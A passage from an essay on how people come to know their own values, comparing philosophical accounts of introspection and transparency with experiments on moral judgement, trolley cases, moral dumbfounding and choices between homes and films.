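Transparency works best for values if Gary Watson was right that a person's values are her judgements about what is good. Such a judgement is a belief, or very like one, so Byrne's safer rule applies. The woman on the footbridge can ask whether it is wrong to use a person as a means, find that she thinks it is, and thereby learn one of her values. But if her values are what she would choose or what she cares about, the method works only as long as her judgements agree with her choices and cares. Because she believes that only wellbeing matters, she will answer "wellbeing" when she asks what is worth valuing, without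 considering her refusal to push the man. She would then be making the typical mistake with this method, which is to report one's theory as one's values.

### Wanting what one does not value

Lauren Ashwell raised this sort of mismatch in a talk, *Knowing Our Desires*. She may judge that exercise is valuable and know that she doesn't want to do any, or know that she wants another drink and think it a bad idea. A defender of transparency can account for the drink by counting anything with something to be said for it as valuable, since the drink would taste nice. But this weaker standard makes the problem with exercise worse. Burning her precious family photographs would keep her warm on a winter's night, so it would count as valuable, yet she has no desire at all to burn them. Byrne's rule about restaurants uses a stricter standard, since an option has to be desirable overall and not just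 in some respect. That rules out burning the photographs, but it also rules out the unwise drink, which she does want.

In a later paper Ashwell changed the cycling case. Suppose the sofa is comfortable and staying on it takes less effort than getting up. Then there is something good about staying, so Byrne can no longer explain why he doesn't follow his rule and conclude that he wants to cycle. Yet he might know that he doesn't want to.

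Byrne answered in 2018 that the person might think the prospect of getting tired outweighs the attractions of cycling. Michael Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, points out that this doesn't help with someone who thinks cycling desirable all things considered. Roche still defends transparency. He thinks judgements and desires usually agree because they have common causes. For example, his interest in personal identity makes him both want to watch the television series *Severance* tonight and think that watching it would be good.

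Roche explains the exceptions in two ways. One is that some apparent desires are only urges. His example is Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit but keeps checking his watch before his break and glancing at a colleague's purse that he knows contains cigarettes. Sinclair may have an urge for nicotine but no desire to smoke. Roche would say the same of Watson's example of a frustrated mother who, for a moment, wants to drown her screaming baby in the bath without thinking it would be in any way good. The other explanation is that Sinclair does want a cigarette and infers this from how cigarettes fill his imagination and how anxious he feels at the thought of going without one. This evidence overrides whatever he would have concluded by asking whether smoking is desirable.

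This is a good defence of the claim that people sometimes learn what they want by transparency. But it leaves the hard cases to inference, which are the cases where people are unsure of their values. If the woman's reaction on the footbridge had agreed with her theory, she would never have wondered what she valued. The distinction between urges and desires also has to be used sparingly, because if every desire that a person judged worthless counted as an urge, desires and judgements would agree by definition. Roche does not go that far, and says his account would work without the distinction.

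Ashwell suggested replacing judgements of value with appearances of value. Her dentist tells her that flossing is desirable and she believes him, but flossing doesn't look attractive to her. Another glass of wine looks attractive even though she has good evidence that it would be a mistake. Her suggestion better fits the case of the woman on the footbridge, to whom pushing the man looks dreadful whatever the woman's moral theory implies.

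But Ashwell concluded that people need more than the appearance of desirability to know what they want. People can like something and feel no motivation to get it, and some evidence suggests that liking and motivation depend on different physical systems. Also, if desirability looked like a plain property of a chocolate cake, as its colour does, small children should assume that everybody wants what they want. Yet by about two and a half they already talk about people wanting different things, although they are slower to make the same allowance for beliefs. Ashwell decided that people have to notice an inner push or pull as well as the cake. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that Byrne, Ashwell and Richard Moran all either fail to explain why people have authority about their own desires or give accounts that are not really outward-looking.

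### Making up one's mind

Moran agrees that people answer questions about their minds by looking at the world, but he gives a different explanation. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that someone who asks herself whether she fears unemployment normally considers whether unemployment is something to fear. She weighs the reasons, and her fear follows her conclusion. She knows her attitude because she has just settled it. If she doesn't know, it is usually because she hasn't made up her mind.

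Moran accepts that people can find out about their own attitudes in other ways. A therapist might convince a patient that she feels betrayed. But if the patient can see no reason to feel that way, and her opinion on the matter makes no difference to the feeling, Moran thinks she is estranged from it and has learned about it as she would learn about somebody else's. He does not count this as ordinary self-knowledge, however reliable the therapist is.

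People can find out what they intend by thinking about what to do. A man who is asked whether he intends to take a job can think about whether to take it, and once he decides to, he intends to. This works less well for desires, which don't always follow reasons. Quassim Cassam's *What Do You Really Want?*, an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, describes someone whose doctor has told him to cut down on drinking. He has a good reason not to want a gin and tonic, but he wants one anyway. If he tried to work out what he wants by thinking about what he ought to want, he would get the wrong answer. Cassam thinks philosophers write about *homo philosophicus*, whose desires always follow his reasons, much as economists are often accused of writing about *homo economicus*, who is always rational.

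Krista Lawlor makes a related objection in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009). She says that what a person wants and what to want are separate questions. Someone can set aside whether a plan is feasible or would please her family, and ask whether she wants it. She may need to know that before she can decide what to aim for.

Values fall somewhere between intentions and desires, because endorsing something is at least part of valuing it. Suppose a psychologist convinced the woman on the footbridge that she refuses to push the man because she is repelled by killing with her own hands. She could still ask whether to treat this as one of her values or as squeamishness, and Moran is right that she could not decide this just by learning more about herself.

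But by deciding, she may change the subject. Ashwell mentions a criticism by Brie Gertler of Evans's procedure: if a person takes in new evidence while she considers a question, she does not find out what her state of mind was when she began. A woman who thinks about the footbridge all afternoon and ends up endorsing a rule against using people knows what she thinks by evening. She may not know whether she accepted any such rule at lunchtime, when she said she wouldn't push. (The line between discovery and decision gets even less clear if, as Derek Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, judgements about what one most wants can partly make themselves true.)

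### Katherine's second child

Lawlor thinks people often have to infer what they want. In her example, a young mother called Katherine is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her. She can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or something else, and she doesn't know if she wants another child.

When Katherine puts away clothes that her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. An acquaintance reveals that she is pregnant, and Katherine feels something that could be envy. She asks herself why she keeps thinking about babies. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether the thought lasts, and she puts off giving the old baby clothes to charity, partly to see what it is like to live as someone who wants a second child. She might also notice that in all her daydreams the new baby is exactly like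 her son, and conclude that she wants to have him all over again rather than have a second child.

Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine is asking what causes her daydreams, not whether it would be reasonable to want a child, and the desire is her best explanation. Lawlor gives two signs that such an explanation is right. It makes sense of Katherine's past daydreams, and it changes her later ones. She begins to feel hope or excitement, and she asks how they might manage to have a child instead of whether she wants one. Neither sign is conclusive, because some people so dislike not knowing what they want that they seize on the first answer and live by it, and they may feel at ease too.

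Moran would normally explain Katherine's ignorance as a failure to make up her mind, while Lawlor would say that she may have a definite desire but name the wrong cause. Perhaps she envies the acquaintance for her youth or her husband.

Many philosophers object that it doesn't feel as if we infer our desires. A thirsty man just knows that he wants a drink. Lawlor accepts that this may be true of simple desires. But she adds that people might infer a desire without noticing, because once they recognise it, the images and sensations that led them to it seem like part of having it. This is possible, but it would make how self-knowledge feels weak evidence for either side, including for the inferences Lawlor describes in Katherine.

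### Cassam on values and character

Cassam extends Lawlor's approach to cover values in *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. He thinks philosophers have spent too much time on trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. Substantial self-knowledge is knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. Getting it usually takes effort and can involve obstacles, and it is connected to how a person sees herself. He believes the two kinds differ in degree, and that people get both by inference. Even the drinker in the restaurant infers what he wants from how he reacts when he imagines or remembers a gin and tonic, though he may do it too fast to notice.

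Tony Benn, the British Labour politician, asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Cassam doubts that Benn could have answered by checking whether he agreed with a list of socialist doctrines. If valuing is desiring to desire, as Lewis thought, Benn needed to know whether he desired to desire equality and social justice. He also needed to know whether he tended to explain political events as a socialist would. His conduct wouldn't have settled the question, since Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived very well, yet it would be hard to argue that he was not a socialist. Conversely, a man may treat people of every race impeccably but feel moral solidarity only with his own. To discover this, he would have to attend to what he thinks and feels as well as what he does.

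To make such inferences, a person needs what Cassam calls a theory, though it can be simple and she may be unable to state it. She needs some idea of what socialism or generosity is, and of what would be evidence of it. Cassam accepts that, as a result, people with better theories can know more about themselves.

Cassam's most useful example comes from Proust. Marcel has analysed his feelings and concluded that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, feels almost unbearable anguish, and realises that he loves her. Martha Nussbaum thinks the anguish itself is Marcel's knowledge that he loves Albertine, so he has nothing to infer. Cassam replies that people also feel anguish when they lose someone they depend on but do not love, so Marcel has to interpret what he feels. Cassam seems to be right, which means that Marcel could also be wrong when he concludes that he loves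 her. Before the news came, Marcel wrongly assumed he would not mind if Albertine left. The woman on the footbridge may be making a similar mistake, because she has only imagined the man on the bridge.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) agrees with Cassam that people tend not to know what they really value. But Cassam thinks self-knowledge is worth having only for its effects on a person's life, while Schwitzgebel thinks people who lack it are missing something important even if they are happy.

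### Reading one's own mind like someone else's

Peter Carruthers goes further than Lawlor. In the preface to *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people rely on interpretation even to know their own current thoughts, which nearly everybody thinks is easy. On his account, people work out what others think from what they say and do, and they apply the same capacity to themselves. He sets aside knowledge of one's character and abilities, which everybody agrees is hard to get.

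Carruthers allows one important difference between the two cases. As Roche notes, Carruthers thinks people have access to their own sensory states, including mental images, without interpreting anything. So the woman on the footbridge has data that her friend lacks, such as the words "I couldn't do that" in her inner speech. But she still has to work out what the words express, just as her friend would if she said them aloud. She might be judging that it would be wrong to push the man, or predicting that she would lose her nerve.

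If Carruthers is right, a person can be wrong about what she is currently judging, and her mistaken belief will feel like direct knowledge. Her mistakes about herself should also resemble her mistakes about other people. For example, when asked why she refused to do something, she may sincerely give the reason she would expect anyone in her place to have. If that reason did not produce her judgement, she is confabulating. Experiments can test how often people do this.

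### The argument for limited access

Sotala claims in *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* that people lack conscious access to the processes behind their values.

1. The processes that produce a person's moral judgements partly constitute her values.
2. Introspection delivers only the products of those processes, such as verdicts, feelings and images.
3. The process is not evident from the products alone.
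4. So introspection alone does not reveal a person's values.

Because the first premise is qualified by "partly", the conclusion must mean that introspection does not completely reveal her values. She could still know some of them.

The footbridge case supports the first premise. The woman could refuse because she flinched or because she holds to a rule, and she would seem to have different values in each case. Someone who defines values by choices will disagree, because on that view two people who would choose alike in every possible situation have the same values, whatever they think or feel. The woman could then discover her values by imagining what she would choose in different situations, as long as she doesn't make Marcel's mistake.

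Moran's account also conflicts with the first premise, because he focuses on what a person endorses when she deliberates, whatever caused her first reaction. Byrne and Fernández must reject the premise too if transparency is to reveal a person's values. Someone who uses their method attends to the option in front of her. Roche says that she need not learn that she has made a judgement about the option, let alone how that judgement led to her answer. She certainly doesn't learn what caused the judgement.

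Lawlor and Cassam can accept the first premise. They disagree with the third if it means that nobody could work out the process from its products, because Katherine reasons from dozens of feelings and daydreams back to their cause. But they can accept it if it means only that the products alone are not enough to identify the process. The conclusion is then true but less discouraging. Introspection gives Katherine her evidence, but she needs a theory of what causes what to use it, and how well she comes to know herself depends on how good that theory is. For example, if the woman on the footbridge assumes that every strong refusal comes from a principle, she will conclude that hers does too.

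Carruthers accepts the conclusion but would consider the second premise too generous to introspection, which he thinks delivers only words and images that the person takes to express a verdict, not the verdict itself. The philosophers most likely to reject the premise are those who believe in an inner sense, a sort of scanner in the mind that detects mental states. Byrne doubts that this sense exists. He argues that if people detected their sensations this way, the scanner should sometimes break down, leaving a person who could tell that she had an itch only by noticing that she was scratching. No such person seems to have been found. Even if there is a scanner, it might detect the woman's horror at pushing the man but miss whatever produced the horror, and then the second premise would still be true. She could not settle this by introspecting more carefully, because if introspection missed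 a process, she would not notice that anything was missing.

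## Experiments on what people can report about their judgements

Psychologists can test how well people know the causes of their judgements by varying a cause and seeing whether anyone mentions it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made this approach famous. In one study, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked shoppers for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

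Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes. In their view, people explain their own judgements using general ideas about what usually causes such judgements, for instance that shoppers like well-made stockings. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In support, Nisbett and Wilson found that observers who hadn't made the judgement often gave the same explanations as participants who had.

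The comparison with observers became a main target of criticism. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the comparison cannot serve its purpose of distinguishing introspection from guessing. If a participant and an observer agree, both may have guessed, or the participant may have looked inward and reported the truth, which the observer guessed correctly. The paper also called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and blamed some of their results on demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest to participants what the experimenter wants to hear. For example, a shopper who is asked why she prefers a pair of stockings may reasonably assume that she is expected to talk about the stockings themselves.

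The stockings result is also weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Suppose a shopper worked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. She was comparing quality, as she said, and position mattered only because it determined which pair she examined last. She didn't know everything that influenced her choice, but she was right about what she was trying to do, and her choice doesn't show that she valued things on the right. To describe her values, a person needs to know which features of a situation she is responding to, and the stockings were identical.

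### Three principles and the reasons people gave

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, first established which features of moral cases changed people's verdicts, and then checked whether people mentioned those features when they explained their verdicts. The 332 participants rated 30 test cases on a website called the Moral Sense Test, using a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The researchers built 18 pairs from these cases, and the two cases in each pair differed in only one respect.

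Six pairs tested whether people think harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by an omission. Another six tested whether they think harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and the last six tested whether they think harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. Several pairs were variations on the footbridge. Frank pushes a man off the bridge to slow a runaway boxcar and save five people. Evan does the same without touching the man, by pulling a lever that drops him off the bridge. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall in order to save the five. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops a man in front of it.

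Average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, though in one contact pair the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Participants then saw up to five pairs side by side, were reminded which case in each pair they had judged more permissible, and explained why. The researchers asked only about pairs where the participant's ratings fitted the principle. They received 591 explanations, threw out 65 that were nonsensical or showed a misunderstanding, and coded the other 526. An explanation counted as sufficient if it included any factual difference between the two cases that could account for the participant's ratings. In 95 per cent of sufficient explanations, this was the difference the researchers had in mind.

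| The explanation | Action pairs | Contact pairs | Intention pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a mistake or relied on invented facts | 10% | 32% | 29% |

An explanation could fall into more than one row, and the coders did not agree well about which reasons failed to fit.

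Most people could explain why they had judged an action worse than an omission. When the cases differed in physical contact, people could usually name that feature but often didn't want to stand by it as a reason. One participant suspected that pulling a line had merely seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that "that view is hard to justify now." Cushman and colleagues think that these participants judged by intuition, worked out afterwards what had influenced them, and then decided that it shouldn't have. When the cases differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, fewer than a third of explanations were sufficient. They concluded that this distinction operates as unconscious "or at least inexpressible" knowledge.

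They also suspected some participants of confabulating. People who had no good explanation sometimes said they must have clicked the wrong button, or assumed that a victim would survive when the story said otherwise. Honest reports of slips should have been equally common for all three principles, but participants gave these explanations for 9 per cent of the intention and contact pairs they had judged and 5 per cent of the action pairs.

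This argument is weakened by the noise in people's ratings. The average gap between the two cases in a pair was about 0.9 points for action and 0.5 points each for contact and intention, and individual answers varied by much more than that. When the real effect is small, more of the people who give the expected answer do so by accident, and more of those who say they made a mistake really did. But noise cannot explain the main result, because people explained their contact judgements almost twice as often as their intention judgements, even though the gaps were about the same size.

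### A larger survey of trolley cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, used the same website to collect answers from about 5,000 people. To avoid order effects, they compared only the first case each person judged. In one case, Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, can turn it away from five people and towards one, and 89 per cent of those who judged this case said she may do so. In another, Frank can stop the train by shoving a large man off a footbridge, and only 11 per cent of those who judged that case said he may.

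Unlike Denise, Frank touches his victim, uses him as a means and exposes him to a danger that was not there before. So the researchers wrote a second pair of cases that differ only in whether the death is a means. In both, a man near a switch can send the train down a side track, where hitting something heavy will slow it enough for the five to escape. In Oscar's case, the heavy thing is an object, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. In Ned's case, it is the man himself, much as in Thomson's loop variant. Of the people asked, 72 per cent judged Oscar's choice permissible and 56 per cent judged Ned's permissible. The 16-point difference is good evidence that the distinction affects some people's judgements, but it also suggests that many people ignore it.

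The researchers then looked at explanations from 597 people who would let Denise turn the train but would not let Frank shove the man. They discarded 267 that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. They judged 70 per cent of the remaining 330 insufficient, although naming any factual difference would have been enough. Some people wrote that it was just a gut feeling. Others justified the first judgement by counting lives and the second by saying that killing is wrong, but didn't say why the numbers stopped mattering.

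The discarded answers make the 70 per cent hard to interpret. A person who didn't believe that one man could stop a train may have been giving her real reason for refusing. If none of the discarded answers were accurate, about 17 per cent of the 597 gave an adequate explanation. If all of them were, the figure would be about 61 per cent, but that is too high because some of the discarded answers were blank.

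The Ned and Oscar experiment has a cleaner design but provides much less evidence. When people saw both cases in one session, only about 6 per cent judged them differently, presumably because the texts were so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases, on average 20 weeks later, and asked them about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's choice permissible but not Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of their explanations, and 20 of the remaining 23 were insufficient. With so few explanations left, the true share of people who could give a sufficient one might be anywhere from 2 to 34 per cent.

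Hauser resigned from Harvard in 2011 after the university found him responsible for scientific misconduct, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity reported that he had fabricated and falsified data. Those findings concerned experiments on monkeys, not the web surveys. Hauser did not code the explanations in either survey. Cushman and a colleague coded them in the 2006 study, with Young breaking ties, and Young and Cushman coded them in the 2007 study.

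### No access, or no words

To explain her verdicts on Ned and Oscar, a participant in these studies only had to write that in one story there was something heavy behind the man. She didn't have to state the difference between means and side effects. That difference is hard to state, and Thomson herself gave up her first attempt, so a person could know she was responding to it and still fail to put it into words.

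A lack of words also doesn't easily explain why some people denied any moral difference. Someone who knows there is a difference but can't describe it should still say that there is one. In 17 per cent of the explanations for intention pairs, people said there was none, even though they had just rated the cases differently.

Still, having the right words seems to help people explain their judgements somewhat. In the survey by Hauser and colleagues, people who had studied moral philosophy gave sufficient explanations only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for everyone else. Their verdicts were almost the same as other people's: 91 per cent of them said Denise could turn the train, against 89 per cent of the rest, and 11 per cent of both groups said Frank could shove the man. So their studies may have helped them explain a judgement they would have made anyway.

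Good explanations are also an uncertain sign of access because participants had both cases in front of them and could have found the difference by comparing the texts. It is easier to spot that one man pushes and another pulls a lever than that one death is useful and another is not. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The 81 per cent for action pairs may therefore overstate how many people knew what they were responding to when they made the judgement.

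Giving people a list of possible reasons to choose from could separate the two problems. Hauser and colleagues object that a person who picked the right reason might just be rationalising, so a correct choice would not prove that she had access to her reason. But an incorrect choice would still be informative, because a person who cannot recognise her reason when she reads it is not just having trouble putting it into words.

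### Moral dumbfounding

People sometimes stick to a verdict even after admitting that they have no reason for it. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy demonstrated this in 2000 with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are both at college and are travelling together in France. *Reasons or rationalizations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, reproduces the story. One night Julie and Mark decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people say this was wrong. They mention birth defects or emotional damage, and the researcher points out that the story rules these out. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons."

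Royzman, Kim and Leeman argued in 2015 that the people in these studies do have reasons for their judgements, and that researchers wrongly dismiss those reasons. They asked participants whether they could really believe that the sex would have no bad effects on Julie and Mark's relationship or on anyone close to them. They also asked whether violating an established moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Anyone who doubted that the act was harmless, or who thought that breaking the norm was wrong in itself, had a reason to condemn it and so did not count as dumbfounded. This left 4 dumbfounded people out of 53. Royzman, Kim and Leeman interviewed those four and pointed out the inconsistencies in their answers. Two of them changed their verdict and one changed her view about norms, which left one person, or 2 per cent.

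McHugh and colleagues reply that agreeing with a reason does not show that the reason produced the judgement. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When John mentions that the beach will be packed because of a surfing competition, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", endorsing a reason that had nothing to do with his decision. They also note that an interviewer who points out people's inconsistencies pressures them to be consistent, so the fall from four to one may show how people react to that pressure.

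In three online studies, McHugh and colleagues showed participants the story and a series of replies to common objections. Participants then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table shows how many chose the last answer, under different rules for excluding participants.

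| Who was left out | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Everyone who endorsed a harm or norm reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Only those who also stated that reason unprompted | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but harm reasons counted only if the person applied them consistently | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

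The best evidence against Royzman's rule comes from people who saw nothing wrong with the incest. The third study had 125 such people, and the rule would have removed 66 of them because they endorsed a reason to condemn it. Since they didn't condemn it, that reason cannot have been guiding their judgement. Even after applying the rule, 11 per cent of the people left in that study were dumbfounded.

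McHugh and colleagues' own rules have a weakness too, because they require people to state a reason unprompted and so count anyone who has a reason but can't articulate it as having none. To test whether people applied the harm principle consistently, the researchers asked whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and about risky activities in general. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study applied it throughout. But a person can accept bruises on a rugby field and still object to risking a family relationship, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

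Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but not the usual response. Of the participants who still called the act wrong when they had to choose, roughly a quarter said they had no reason, and the rest thought they could give one.

Dumbfounding is less clearly evidence that people don't know their own values. Cushman and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that the verdicts required a principle more complicated than "sex between brother and sister is wrong". A dumbfounded person may know that she holds this principle and hold it as basic. She cannot justify it further, but many people couldn't say why pain is bad either, and nobody infers that they are unaware of being against pain. The trolley studies are better evidence that people have limited access to their values, because participants' verdicts there followed a distinction they did not mention.

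### Choices between homes and films

Studies of everyday choices have found much more self-knowledge. In Morris, Carlson and colleagues' *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic for the homes. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

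The researchers fitted computer models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight she had actually given each feature. They then calculated the correlation between her reported and fitted weights, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

About half of the participants in the home studies and 15 per cent in the film study relied on a single feature, so they had the easy task of naming it. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features. The researchers described three shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every feature considered, and asked participants which they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got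 the whole combination right, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

To find out whether participants were just inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and estimated that participant's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The participants did better, although they had no such bonus. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. This comparison is more informative than Nisbett and Wilson's because the researchers could check both sets of answers against the choices as well as against each other.

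The participants evidently knew something that the observers didn't. That knowledge might have come from introspection, but a participant could also have remembered how she chose her last flat, or known that she is the kind of person who hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues think such memories and general self-knowledge are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age and other demographics. They accept that this doesn't settle the matter. Carruthers could also accept the result, since on his account participants could draw on inner speech and mental images that observers had no access to.

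Before publishing, the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 on average. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. They were much better at predicting how many participants would describe their own method correctly. Their average guess was 36 per cent, and the results were 35 and 36 per cent.

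Individual accuracy varied widely around the average, with some participants describing their choices almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. How reflective and insightful participants rated themselves on questionnaires did not predict their accuracy. So people's confidence that they know what matters to them is poor evidence that they do.

### How close to perfect self-knowledge

In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) found lower correlations in a similar experiment. Their participants made 14 choices, each between three options with six features, and then said what percentage of their decision had depended on each feature. Reported and fitted weights correlated at about 0.5 for homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, and at 0.39 for songs.

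These figures are not directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who calculated a correlation across the features for each person. On that measure, participants get credit for knowing how most people choose. If size matters more to most people than the state of the kitchen, for example, a participant can use that knowledge to answer. This is partly why observers could reach 0.63. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across people for each feature, to test whether the people who said they cared most about commuting time were the ones whose choices depended on it most. Knowing how most people choose doesn't help with that, because the measure depends on differences between people.

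Their measure also has a low ceiling, because 14 choices are too few to estimate anyone's weights precisely. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly in line with their reported weights, the correlations reached only 0.59 to 0.65. The real participants were therefore closer to the ceiling than a correlation of 0.5 suggests, and their shortfall was statistically significant only for homes. On other measures, the real participants did clearly worse than the simulated ones in all four domains.

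Another result, from the first study, is easier to interpret. Participants came back a day or two later and chose between new sets of homes. Weights fitted to their first-day choices correctly predicted about 84 per cent of the new choices, and the weights they had reported on the first day predicted about 82 per cent. Asking participants what mattered to them was therefore almost as good a way to predict their choices as analysing their earlier ones.

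In the study of songs, participants chose between three songs described by features such as tempo, length and decade, and later listened to all three. Only 40 per cent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. Among the others, those who knew their weights better lost slightly less enjoyment, but the relationship was weak. People can apparently know how they choose from a description without knowing much about how they will respond to what it describes.

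### Why people did well with homes and badly with trolleys

The tasks in these studies were very different, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Morris and colleagues' participants saw each feature named in a table a hundred times, then rated the same features from a list. Cushman and colleagues' participants had to extract a feature, such as the use of a death as a means, from a story and then think of it again, unprompted, when they explained their judgements. A person might be good at saying how much each item on a list matters to her and bad at noticing that an item is missing. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that features may be harder to report in real choices, where they are rarely laid out in a table.

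People also choose homes differently from how they make moral judgements. Many participants in the home studies probably consciously adopted a rule like "the biggest one I can get", which they could later report by remembering it. Someone who immediately feels that she could not push a man off a bridge has no such rule to remember. The figures for action pairs fit this explanation, since people often deliberately use the familiar distinction between doing something and only letting it happen.

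These differences suggest a moral version of the experiment by Morris and colleagues. Participants would judge a hundred cases laid out in tables, with rows for how many people die, whether the agent acts or stands by, whether he touches the victim, and whether the death is a means. They would then report how much each row had mattered to them, and paid observers would try to estimate this from the participants' verdicts. If participants' reports matched the weights fitted to their verdicts and were more accurate than the observers' estimates, the poor explanations in the trolley studies would look more like a failure to notice or describe a feature than a general inability to introspect. However, a row about means might lead people to start using a distinction that had never affected their judgements before, and the experiment would then be measuring values it had helped to create.

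It would also be harder to get honest reports about moral judgements than about choosing a flat, where people have little reason to hide what influenced them. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate about social choices, because they may prefer not to know about their own biases or not to reveal them. Cushman and colleagues' contact pairs show how this could happen with moral judgements. Many people who had judged pushing worse than pulling a lever said afterwards that touching the victim made no moral difference. If asked how much weight they had given to touching, they might well answer zero, which would be accurate about what they think should matter but wrong about what influenced their judgement. The woman on the footbridge, who believes that only wellbeing counts, would be tempted to give the same answer.

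## The mental processes that produce moral intuitions

When people can't say what influenced their judgements, researchers can try to infer it. They propose a process that turns a situation into a verdict, then check whether its verdicts match people's. Finding the right process would amount to what Sotala called extracting the mental machinery behind a person's values. But the same process can be correctly described in more than one way, which raises the question of which description is needed.

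### Three levels of description

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that scientists need to understand an information-processing system at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. The computational level is what function the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices into a bill. The algorithmic level is how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, add them from the right and carry. The hardware level is what physically carries out those steps, such as cogs or a microchip.

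For the woman who would not push the man off the footbridge, the function pairs every possible case with her verdict on it. The hardware is her brain, and the algorithm is the series of steps between hearing the story and saying no. She might classify the man's death as a means to an end, or the thought of pushing someone might set off an old aversion.

If a person's values are defined by her choices, identifying them requires only the function from situations to choices. On other accounts of valuing, it can also matter whether she refused to do something because of a rule or an immediate aversion. Her verdicts may not reveal which, because different algorithms can compute the same function. Facts about the brain help mainly by making some algorithms less plausible than others.

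### Parsing a case like a sentence

In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), the philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail starts at the computational level, borrowing his concepts from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers can tell immediately that a sentence is ungrammatical, although few can state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people have similar unconscious knowledge of moral principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the analogy suggests that some basic constraints on morality are innate and that each culture settles on one of the moralities those constraints allow.

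On this theory, a person who hears about a runaway train must first infer the structure of the events, much of which the story leaves unstated. She puts the events in order, works out which cause which, and labels the effects as good or bad. Then she assumes that the agent is aiming at the good effect, here the survival of the five. Any event on the causal path from the agent's act to that goal counts as a means, and any event on a branch off that path counts as a side effect.

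Next she applies rules like those of criminal law. One prohibits intentional killing, and another prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. Under the principle of double effect, an act that would otherwise break these rules may be permissible if the agent doesn't intend the harm, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no better option is available.

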